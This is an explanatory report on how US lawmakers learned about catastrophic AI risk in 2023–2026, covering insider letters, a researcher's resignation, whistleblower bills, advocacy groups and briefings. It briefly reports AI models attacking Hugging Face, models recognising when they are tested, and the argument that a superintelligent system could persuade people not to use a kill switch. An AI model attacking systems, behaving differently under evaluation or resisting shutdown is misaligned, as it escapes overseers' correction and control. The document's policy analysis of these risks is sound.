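A much larger and more senior group signed the next big letter. On July 28, 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the statement "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By early August the programmer Simon Willison had counted 1,324 names. They included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival company.

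The signatories argued that no company or country can realistically slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to gain time if automated development, which means using AI to build better AI, began to move faster than oversight. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague.

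OpenAI's help with the text makes its vagueness easier to understand. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters at the Capitol the day after publication that OpenAI had helped shape the language, and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. A letter that Anthropic's chief executive signed and OpenAI helped to word can hardly count as dissent. Congress could learn from it that concern about the pace of AI was widespread and reached the top of the labs, but not which signatories had wanted something much stronger and settled for this.

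### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. Coxon was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports Coxon's criticisms of both companies. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work. *An Anthropic researcher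 quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Coxon did not call either company's safety work fake, but thought it inadequate for the pressure the companies faced. He also did not think private companies should decide alone whether to build such systems.

Colleagues who were staying at Anthropic then publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably act as people intend. "Jacob is correct," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

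Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity. He said AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, even though researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton, a third Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

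Coxon was more measured in an interview the next day. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was concerned about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He also said that models now routinely recognize when researchers are testing them, which makes the tests harder to trust. His warning was about incentives, though a politician who had read only the post might have expected him to have evidence of misconduct.

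### The reaction in Congress

The post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 (Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026). Lawmakers who don't usually say much about AI spoke up too, and Reuters judged the response broader than after earlier warnings from lab staff (*‘AI could kill all humans’*, 2026).

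Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, with a handful of Republicans, writes Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. They had many different remedies in mind:

- Ted Lieu promoted the kill switch bill that he and Nathaniel Moran had introduced in July.
- Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, who also held a briefing on AI that month, said he and Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
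- Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI.
- Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee.
- Ted Cruz, who called the risk "scary as hell", pointed to the bill on catastrophic risks that he was writing with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar.

Moran himself was more cautious. He wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for deliberate and prudent lawmaking.

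Several of these ideas predate Coxon's resignation in September. According to Reuters, Thune had already spent some time on the Senate bill by late July, so the resignation cannot have started the talks over it. Coxon probably made the talks more urgent and gave senators a reason to discuss them in public. He did not supply the content of any of these proposals, and his post contained little that would help a staffer draft one.

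People who agreed that something must be done still disagreed a good deal about what. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, said the issue was "so straightforward" because even the industry wanted rules. But Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were skeptical and feared that the result would let the industry police itself.

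House leaders did very little. Republicans controlled both chambers, and Solender found no sign that the House leadership considered the matter urgent. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess and the election. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time on a narrow bill about data centers, and told CNN that he wanted a "partnership" with AI companies. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group of representatives wrote to House leaders on September 16, asking them to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur". President Trump had largely dismissed such concerns as fearmongering, according to Hallas's *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (2026). Many Democrats talked about taking up AI in 2027 if they won a majority.

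"I think he's wrong," the ranking Democrat on one committee said of Coxon, speaking to Solender on condition of anonymity. The lawmaker added that people who bring extreme predictions to the office usually damage their own credibility. Discounting such predictions is sensible for someone who hears from lobbyists all day, most of whom exaggerate. But it is a poor way to assess this claim, because a correct warning about extinction would sound just as extreme as a mistaken one.

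The same member wanted a select committee so that their own staff would not have to spend time learning about AI. The office therefore had little capacity to examine the forecast it rejected. Some of the members who accepted the forecast within a day or two probably had little capacity to examine it either.

### Alarm inside the companies in November

In late November, employees again reached Congress through the press, this time anonymously. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that recent advances had raised doubts about whether the companies could safely release future models. Researchers had not found a way to control the most advanced systems. Some thought the problem was technical and fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

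*The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that senators responded within a day. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, called for safeguards and "independent examiners in these companies, now". Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said that inaction was not an option. Sanders again asked for a pause. Brian Schatz of Hawaii said it was "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until next year. He may also have had his own party in mind, since Democrats were due to take a majority in January, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026).

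The senators gave a simpler version of the message. Schatz called the alarm "nearly universal", but two dozen unnamed people at two companies can't establish that, and the senators' statements left out the insiders' disagreement about whether the problem could be fixed. That disagreement matters for policy. If better engineering can solve the problem, examiners and release rules may be enough, and if it can't, Sanders has the stronger case. Kelly's proposal is useful either way, because examiners could help find out who is right.

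### How much a warning proves

Skeptics have long suspected that talk of extinction is advertising, because it makes the product sound powerful. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports this suspicion and Coxon's denial that his post was a "marketing stunt". His resignation is stronger evidence of his sincerity than the denial, because he left after four months and Anthropic's equity starts to vest after six. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so someone who privately thought the danger was hype would have had good reason to stay two more months.

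Coxon and Kokotajlo very likely meant what they said. Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, but his post seems unlikely to have served that financial interest, since he attacked OpenAI too and the rules he prompted people to demand would bind it. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign in 2024 was similar evidence of sincerity, and perhaps stronger, because he expected to lose shares he had already earned.

Sincere employees can still be mistaken. A researcher who works on pretraining learns a lot about how fast models are improving but much less about whether governments will step in or whether somebody will solve alignment in the next ten years, and a forecast of extinction depends on both. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent is a personal judgment, and he offered no calculation that a staffer could check.

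His statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence deserves more weight because it describes the present, he leads that work, and admitting it could embarrass his employer shortly before a stock offering. A member of Congress can act on it without taking a view on the 10 percent, for example by asking each lab at a hearing what its plan is.

The employees who speak up are also not a random sample. People often join a safety team because they already worry about the risk, and those who are less worried have little reason to say publicly that they are staying. The most worried researchers may never have joined a lab, which would bias the sample in the opposite direction. Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Benton worked at one company and saw much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four unconnected people. Marks presented his remark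 about senior employees as his own observation, and it would be more useful if someone had measured it.

Surveys help a little with this. AI Impacts, a research group, polled machine learning researchers in 2022, and the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10 percent for a question about losing control of advanced AI, which Nolan calls close to Hubinger's. But Hubinger was talking about the next decade, while the survey question set no deadline, so his estimate is much more alarming than the typical researcher's was in 2022. Fewer than one in five of those invited replied, so the survey has a selection problem of its own, and AI has advanced enormously since then. Still, it suggests that serious concern was never confined to a few people who resigned.

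The size of Coxon's audience is also not evidence of whether he is right. Lichtenberg notes that the data centers behind AI had become deeply unpopular by September, which made the public receptive to the post. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep repeating it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Sharma had warned that "the world is in peril" seven months earlier and reached about a hundredth as many people. An office that took Coxon seriously because of the view count had no better evidence about AI than it had in February.

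### Whistleblower protection

Politicians could learn more from lab employees if those employees could safely share details. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with members of both parties, including Klobuchar, Schatz and Hawley. Jay Obernolte and Lieu, who disagree about much else in AI policy, led the House version.

The bill would forbid employers to fire, demote, threaten or otherwise punish current or former employees and contractors for reporting certain problems to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress or a manager. It covers violations of federal law in developing or using AI, and security lapses of the kind Saunders had described to the Senate, which could let somebody steal the technology. It also covers a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public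 health or national security. This last category addresses the main complaint in "A Right to Warn", because the danger need not involve a crime.

Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. Those who won could get their jobs back, double back pay and damages. Employees could not sign these rights away in a severance agreement or an arbitration clause.

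Coxon's post would probably fall outside the bill, because he wrote to the public and the bill protects reports to officials and managers. A court might also find his warning too general. The bill would do more for an employee who knew that a model had failed a particular test and wanted to tell a Senate committee. Congress has not passed the bill. If it doesn't do so before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

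Some states and cities have acted on their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars the largest frontier labs from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might cover Hubinger but not a pretraining researcher like Coxon.

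In New York City, Council Speaker Julie Menin proposed giving whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for violations they report. She also asked Coxon to testify at a council hearing on October 5, 2026, and he agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Her office also expected Kokotajlo, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, Anthropic's Logan Graham, and representatives of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accepted only after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. Hearing critics and companies on the same day lets officials ask each side about the other's claims, which members of Congress could not do with a post on X. Whistleblowers would receive Menin's proposed reward only if a violation led to a fine, so it would not cover an employee who, like Coxon, worries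 about what competition may do to a lab later.

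## Briefings by independent researchers and advocacy groups

Researchers and advocates outside the AI labs have no lab job to lose, and most have never signed a lab's confidentiality agreement. But they usually know less than lab employees about unreleased models, and they have to persuade busy congressional offices to meet with them. Some are scientists invited by a senator. Many others work for nonprofits that want a particular law, and they approach Congress uninvited.

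### From first email to follow-up

Orpheus, the Center for AI Safety researcher who met staffers in May and June 2023, had done little policy work before. Orpheus first asked 10 to 20 people in AI governance whether to go. Most thought the idea was important but weren't sure how to carry it out well, and hardly any had discussed AI risk with a staffer. One prominent figure told Orpheus not to go, according to Orpheus and hath. People in the field feared that clumsy newcomers would damage the work of those already in Washington.

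The first email, a short one sent in bulk to technology staffers, introduced the center and mentioned that Orpheus was preparing comments for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that had asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. This official consultation gave Orpheus an ordinary reason to ask for a meeting.

Orpheus and the staffers usually met in the congressional office or over Zoom. Orpheus began by asking whether the staffer had questions about AI or would rather hear about the center's work, and most chose to hear about the work. Orpheus talked about the security risks of advanced AI and some ideas for regulating frontier models, including licensing, then stopped for questions. Some staffers wanted to know more about extinction, and others asked what to do about deepfakes.

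Many staffers also asked for draft legislation, but Orpheus had only a set of comments that ended up more than 20 pages long. A staffer can show a short draft bill to a legislative director, who can see what the member would be sponsoring, while a long policy paper leaves the office to work out the bill itself. Orpheus concluded that offices take visitors with draft text more seriously, and halfway through the trip started carrying a one-page summary. Three years later, Anthropic gave much the same reason for sending its own draft bill to congressional offices.

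Once the comments were finished in June, Orpheus sent a follow-up to everyone and wrote personally to the most interested staffers. Only about one office in ten had plans for an AI bill. Orpheus thought most of the trip's value came from the few staffers who kept sending questions, introduced colleagues or wanted to work together on proposals. About four of them cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help a bill advance.

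Staffers are polite to everybody, so a friendly meeting is weak evidence that they trust a visitor. Introducing the visitor to the member or sharing an unfinished bill is stronger evidence, because the staffer takes a small risk by doing either.

Orpheus also softened the message by usually mentioning loss of control and superintelligence among other dangers, and seldom as the main point. Orpheus later regretted this and blamed a culture among AI safety advocates in Washington that discouraged people from saying plainly what they believed. Some of the staffers probably left thinking the risk was less serious than Orpheus believed.

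### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, a separate group despite its similar name, tried to maintain a permanent presence in Congress rather than visit occasionally. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023. In less than two years, the group held 406 congressional meetings while employing an average of about six full-time staff. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, describes half-hour meetings about once a quarter with most of the staffers responsible for AI in the House and Senate. He was startled by how many had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks.

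The center also held panels on subjects such as AI and music or AI and education, mainly to meet staffers who did not know the group. In February 2025 it brought teams from 14 universities to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks to staffers. Representative Bill Foster toured the exhibits for half an hour.

One of the most common questions in the center's meetings was what some other group thought of its proposals. Most offices want to support bills that can pass, so they use advocates both to learn about AI and to find out who would oppose a bill. To answer, advocates need to know other groups' positions as well as the science.

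Unlike Orpheus, the center drafted model legislation, the Responsible AI Act. It published the bill in April 2024 and revised it a year later to rely more on private auditors, which it hoped would appeal to Republicans. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to undergo audits, and would let a small federal office block a model if it was not satisfied with the result.

Green-Lowe says that three congressional offices accepted the center's edits to their bills, such as edits to keep safety officials financially independent. He won't name the offices because that would break Washington custom, so outsiders can't check the claim. None of the bills passed. In an example that is easier to trace, the center endorsed Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, after he pledged to promote AI safety. Kean later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments,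 and Green-Lowe recognized some of the wording from the center's candidate survey.

In the spring of 2025, Green-Lowe wrote on an online forum that the center would have to close within 30 days unless it found more money. Its usual donors had turned it down. When it shut down later that year, it had submitted 15 proposals to offices working on the annual defense and spending bills.

A group like the center depends on a few donors who share its aims, while trade associations can count on dues from member companies. The law also makes it harder to raise money for lobbying. The center could lobby freely under its tax status, but donors could not deduct their gifts, and private foundations face strict limits on paying for lobbying.

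Green-Lowe had expected congressional offices to ask the center for advice after a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to make them want strong AI laws. But the center had been closed for months when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Its staff could take their knowledge to other employers, but congressional staffers who were used to calling the center would have had to find another adviser.

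### ControlAI's meetings in Congress

ControlAI, a nonprofit that first built its campaign in the UK, is much blunter than Orpheus was. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, says the group tells lawmakers about extinction risk "without mincing words". It then asks them to take a public position.

In the US, ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. It supports only measures that address extinction risk, so it won't support a moratorium on data centers. This makes its request easy to understand but makes it harder to work with a member of Congress who wants to start with something smaller.

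ControlAI says it briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices in roughly five months, with about one employee. An outside assessment by lgonza and a co-author gives the same totals but says the briefings took about nine months, which lowers the pace from about 18 offices a month to 10. Either pace would be impressive for one person. ControlAI also briefed far more than the two members Orpheus met in 2023, although many more politicians had heard of AI risk by the time ControlAI gave its briefings.

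These numbers measure access, but they don't show how many members changed their minds, or whether a briefing was an hour with the legislative director or ten minutes with an intern. Outsiders can't look this up, because US lobbying reports list spending and subjects but not individual meetings. ControlAI has better evidence of its effect in the UK, where it keeps a list of politicians who have signed its statement.

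### What 125 signatures measure

ControlAI had no parliamentary contacts when it began emailing British politicians in December 2024. About three employees did this work, and by May 5, 2026, 125 politicians had signed. Of these, 93 sat in the UK Parliament, split almost equally between the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords. The other 32 sat in devolved legislatures, such as those of Scotland and Wales.

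In their assessment, lgonza and their co-author conclude that ControlAI's campaign was among the fastest and most efficient advocacy campaigns they found in recent British politics, and argue that giving ControlAI more money would be among the best ways to reduce extinction risk. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and was founded with help from some of its staff. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and had the chance to comment on the draft. The two declare this potential conflict of interest and invite criticism, which helps readers judge the assessment but doesn't replace an independent check.

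The two compared ControlAI with eight other campaigns. They chose well-known and fairly successful ones, which makes it harder for ControlAI to compare well. The table gives their figures for ControlAI and three of the others, with a monthly rate calculated from the totals.

| Campaign | Signatures | Time | Per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, for binding AI regulation | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 | About 3 |
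| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 10–20 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law | 246 | 5.5 years | 3.7 | 1–2 |

The Big Ask collected names faster than ControlAI, but it had several times the staff, and signing a parliamentary motion commits a member of Parliament (MP) to little. The comparison with the People's Pledge depends on whether one counts all signatories or only MPs. All 87 of its signatories were MPs, compared with only about 46 of ControlAI's, and it recruited MPs more than twice as fast. The People's Pledge also had a sympathetic press and a public that mostly agreed with it already, while ControlAI was asking politicians about a danger that many of them had never heard of.

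Signing the statement is weak evidence that an MP understands that danger. Its first part is that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, which is a fact about what other people think. The second is the claim that "superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security", and the third is a request that the government keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI. An MP could sign because of that promise alone, without having a view on how likely extinction is or knowing why researchers find advanced models hard to control.

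Some signatories had probably not been briefed. ControlAI held a little over 160 meetings, and about 48.5 percent of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting, so meetings account for roughly 80 signatures at most. The other 45 or so seem to have signed by email or before their meeting started. The 48.5 percent figure covers only politicians who agreed to meet, who were presumably more open to the subject than those who ignored the email.

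An interviewer unconnected with ControlAI could test whether the briefings taught the politicians anything by asking them, some months later, to explain the risk and the main objections to it. Without such interviews, the politicians' actions since signing are a better guide than their signatures. The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. In March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's input, drafted an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centers in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Sponsoring an amendment takes more commitment than signing a statement, because the sponsor may have to defend the text in Parliament.

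### An experiment with state legislators

The counts kept by advocacy groups can't show what politicians would have done without the groups' outreach. Political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff avoided this problem in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) by randomly assigning which message about AI they emailed to each of more than 7,300 US state legislators. They worked with The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit.

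In one experiment, researchers emailed legislators expert information about AI, a story about it, or, for comparison, a more generic message. Some emails dealt with the ethical and social effects of AI and others with economic and international competition. The researchers then tracked whether legislators clicked on links to further material and whether they signed up for a webinar on AI policy.

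Expert information and stories each raised engagement by about 30 percent or more over the generic message, and stories worked about as well as expert information. The researchers assigned the messages at random, so the content of the emails very likely caused the difference. State legislators are also good subjects for this test, since many have few or no aides to read their email.

But a click shows curiosity, not understanding or agreement. Few people click on links in unsolicited email, so even with a 30 percent increase, most legislators still didn't click. The emails also went out before ChatGPT was released, when AI was much less familiar. More troublingly, the result suggests that an advocate with a vivid story and poor evidence might get a legislator's attention as easily as one with good evidence. The legislator's office would then have to check the claims, and it may have nobody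 to do so.

### The Sanders briefing

By September 9, 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Bernie Sanders had invited fellow senators to a private, hour-long briefing on AI the following week (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). In his letter, he cited Coxon's post and said that Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions" about AI.

Three speakers were due to attend on September 16. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Ajeya Cotra was one of the independent researchers who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier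 models, published their findings. She could answer questions about the attack, which many lawmakers knew about mainly from the companies involved.

Hinton attended the briefing and warned on his way out that perhaps a year remained to set limits, Fourlis (2026) reports in *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο*. Tegmark said afterwards that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington. He wants an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves drugs before companies can sell them, according to Cirrone (2026) in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, which describes the briefing as bipartisan. The session was private, so outsiders can't easily establish which senators came or what they asked.

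The Senate still had not agreed on a law. That same week, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to fast-track a bill requiring a kill switch for AI. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, clashed with him over it, and the bill was blocked, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). A single objection was enough to block it, as The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) explains.

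Hinton told CNN that week that a kill switch would not work in the long run. He has argued elsewhere that a system much smarter than people could persuade them not to use the switch. Politicians who like the idea would benefit from hearing this, but an advocate trying to pass a kill switch bill has little reason to tell them.

On September 23, Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The briefing can't have given them the idea, because they had announced the plan on September 3, before Sanders chose the speakers. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office that day, set out the main parts: the permanent ban, a temporary pause on advanced AI until a regulator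 had written safety rules, and a push for international agreements.

The bipartisan Senate bill on catastrophic risks had looked more promising. Six days before the briefing, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it as early as the following week. Labs and advocacy groups were giving staffers comments on the unreleased draft. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month and that it was unclear whether a bill would appear before the election. Even if the briefing made senators more worried, it did not quickly settle their disagreements over what to do.

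Congress nevertheless kept inviting outside researchers. On September 30, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a small research nonprofit, testified to Josh Hawley's subcommittee. He estimated about a 50 percent chance that AI companies will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

All three of Sanders's speakers were known for taking catastrophic risk seriously. He had chosen a similar group for a public panel on April 29, where Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger appeared with two Chinese scientists. Hinton has put the odds of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and all four panelists agreed that warnings like his were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*. Responsible Statecraft reports that the audience was mostly staffers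 and progressive activists.

Before the panel, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for asking "foreign nationals" to advise the country on AI rules. The Chinese speakers' nationality is a poor reason to dismiss them, since any international agreement would need China, and American politicians seldom hear directly from its scientists. A better objection is that staffers learn little about how far experts disagree from a panel whose members all agree.

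### Researchers who stress other harms

Some researchers tell politicians that talk of extinction is a distraction. When Sanders announced his ban, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) mentioned critics who regard warnings of doom as industry hype and want more attention to AI's human-scale effects. The argument dates back at least to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied within days that the letter ignored harm companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and spreading synthetic media. They wanted rules requiring companies to disclose their training data and holding them accountable for their products.

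Researchers who study AI's present harms can often show politicians a problem that already exists. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but was no higher than 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. A staffer could understand the result without any training in AI, and the companies, which later released more accurate versions, could repeat the test. Nobody can offer a comparable test of whether superintelligence would kill everyone, so researchers on present harms have an advantage in a short meeting, regardless of which problem is worse.

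Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with warnings that AI could cause human extinction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adapt slowly to new technology. They expect people to keep control of AI through ordinary means such as security engineering, audits and law. They also warn that restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power and make society less able to cope when something goes wrong.

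A politician could agree with Gebru about present harms and still fear extinction, but would find it harder to accept Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast and also vote for Sanders's pause. An office that hears only that "experts disagree about AI risk" can't tell these positions apart. The attack on Hugging Face fits either view of the future, since it can be read as a failure of ordinary security, which better practice would prevent, or as early evidence that labs can't contain the systems they are building.

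The claim that warnings about catastrophic AI risks distract from present harms can be partly tested. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and UK. People who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence about the public but less informative about Congress, where committees have limited time for hearings and working on one AI bill leaves less time for others.

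### Who pays for the briefings

A few wealthy technology investors and founders pay for much of the work on catastrophic risk. The largest funder is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy, where Cotra used to work, gave the Center for AI Safety more than $9 million in 2022 and 2023. The Future of Life Institute got most of its money from Vitalik Buterin, a creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who gave it tokens worth about $665 million in 2021. METR is funded by donations and doesn't take payment from labs for its evaluations, but it depends on the labs for access to unreleased models.

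Groups that work on present harms usually have different donors and less money. Gebru started her research institute, DAIR, in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations. University researchers rely on salaries and grants, which sometimes include money from technology companies. These companies also fund advocacy groups directly, as Google and Amazon have done with Chamber of Progress, which lobbies against many state AI bills.

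Critics say that the first set of donors has tilted Congress toward one view of risk. Brendan Bordelon reported this complaint in the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), which also covered fellowships that place experts in congressional offices. The critics argued that the money drew attention away from present harms and toward licensing rules, which could protect the leading labs from smaller competitors. They also pointed to the donors' ties with those labs. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who also funds AI safety groups.

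Supporters of these donors reply that they fund work on extinction risk because few others will, since no company makes money by showing that its next model should not exist. They can also point out that industry has far better access to government. In the UK, lgonza counted 8.7 industry voices for every other voice in AI meetings with technology department ministers between late 2024 and the end of 2025. The donors' investments also don't fully explain their giving. Licensing might help Anthropic against smaller rivals, but the kind of ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants would probably cost Anthropic's shareholders a lot of money.

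The closure of the Center for AI Policy also complicates the criticism that donors simply bought influence for the extinction view. The group had met congressional staffers 406 times to argue for binding rules, so donors with that aim should have been eager to fund it. Green-Lowe complained that people worried about AI safety put too much money into research and too little into advocacy. Donors' preferences may therefore affect which remedies politicians hear about as much as which risks. The donors did not invent the concern, since Hinton is as alarmed as the groups they support and built his career at universities and Google without depending on them. However, they help decide how often congressional offices hear about it.

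## Fellowships, courses and sponsored trips for congressional staff

Advocates who brief a congressional office usually get about half an hour, but fellowships, courses and sponsored trips give other outsiders much longer with the aides who write memos and bills. Nonprofits pay technical experts to work in an office for a year or two, universities teach aides for a few days, and trade groups fly aides to meet companies.

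Congressional aides want help with AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that they often come to him with little more guidance than "my boss wants to do something on AI".

### Fellows who work in congressional offices

Fellows typically come from universities or technology companies and work for a member of Congress or a committee while an outside organization pays their salaries. The American Association for the Advancement of Science runs the oldest of the three main programs. In September 2023, six of its fellows had just begun year-long AI placements in the Senate, according to Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023). They had previously worked in universities, federal agencies and companies such as Microsoft, Meta and Google. Five joined the offices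 of senators from both parties, and the sixth joined the Senate Banking Committee.

Serena Booth advised that committee's Democrats on an AAAS fellowship, and the lessons Booth describes are mostly about government. For example, banks increasingly rent cloud computing and AI models from technology companies, and five of the seven federal financial regulators can examine those suppliers directly. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgages, is one of the two that can't. Booth calls the solution simple and says Congress should give the agency the same power.

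Booth also had to follow a change in the courts, which no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law. Congress now has more reason to write AI laws precisely, which requires aides who understand both the statute and the technology. These issues have little to do with superintelligence, but it took someone inside the committee to notice the gap in mortgage oversight, which a frontier lab would have little reason to mention in a briefing.

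TechCongress, a nonprofit, places technologists in Congress for a year. TechCongress (2026) reports that sixteen fellows arrived in January 2026 and spent three weeks learning how committees divide up subjects, how to write a memo and how to plan a hearing. They interviewed with congressional offices in February and March. TechCongress chooses the fellows, but each office decides whether to take one.

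TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists 15 placements, and nine of the descriptions mention AI. For example, the fellow with Senator Brian Schatz works on AI governance, and the fellow with Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, works on AI for national security. No description mentions loss of control. TechCongress says it sends equal numbers to each party. On this list, eight fellows work for Democrats, six for Republicans and one for the House Appropriations Committee.

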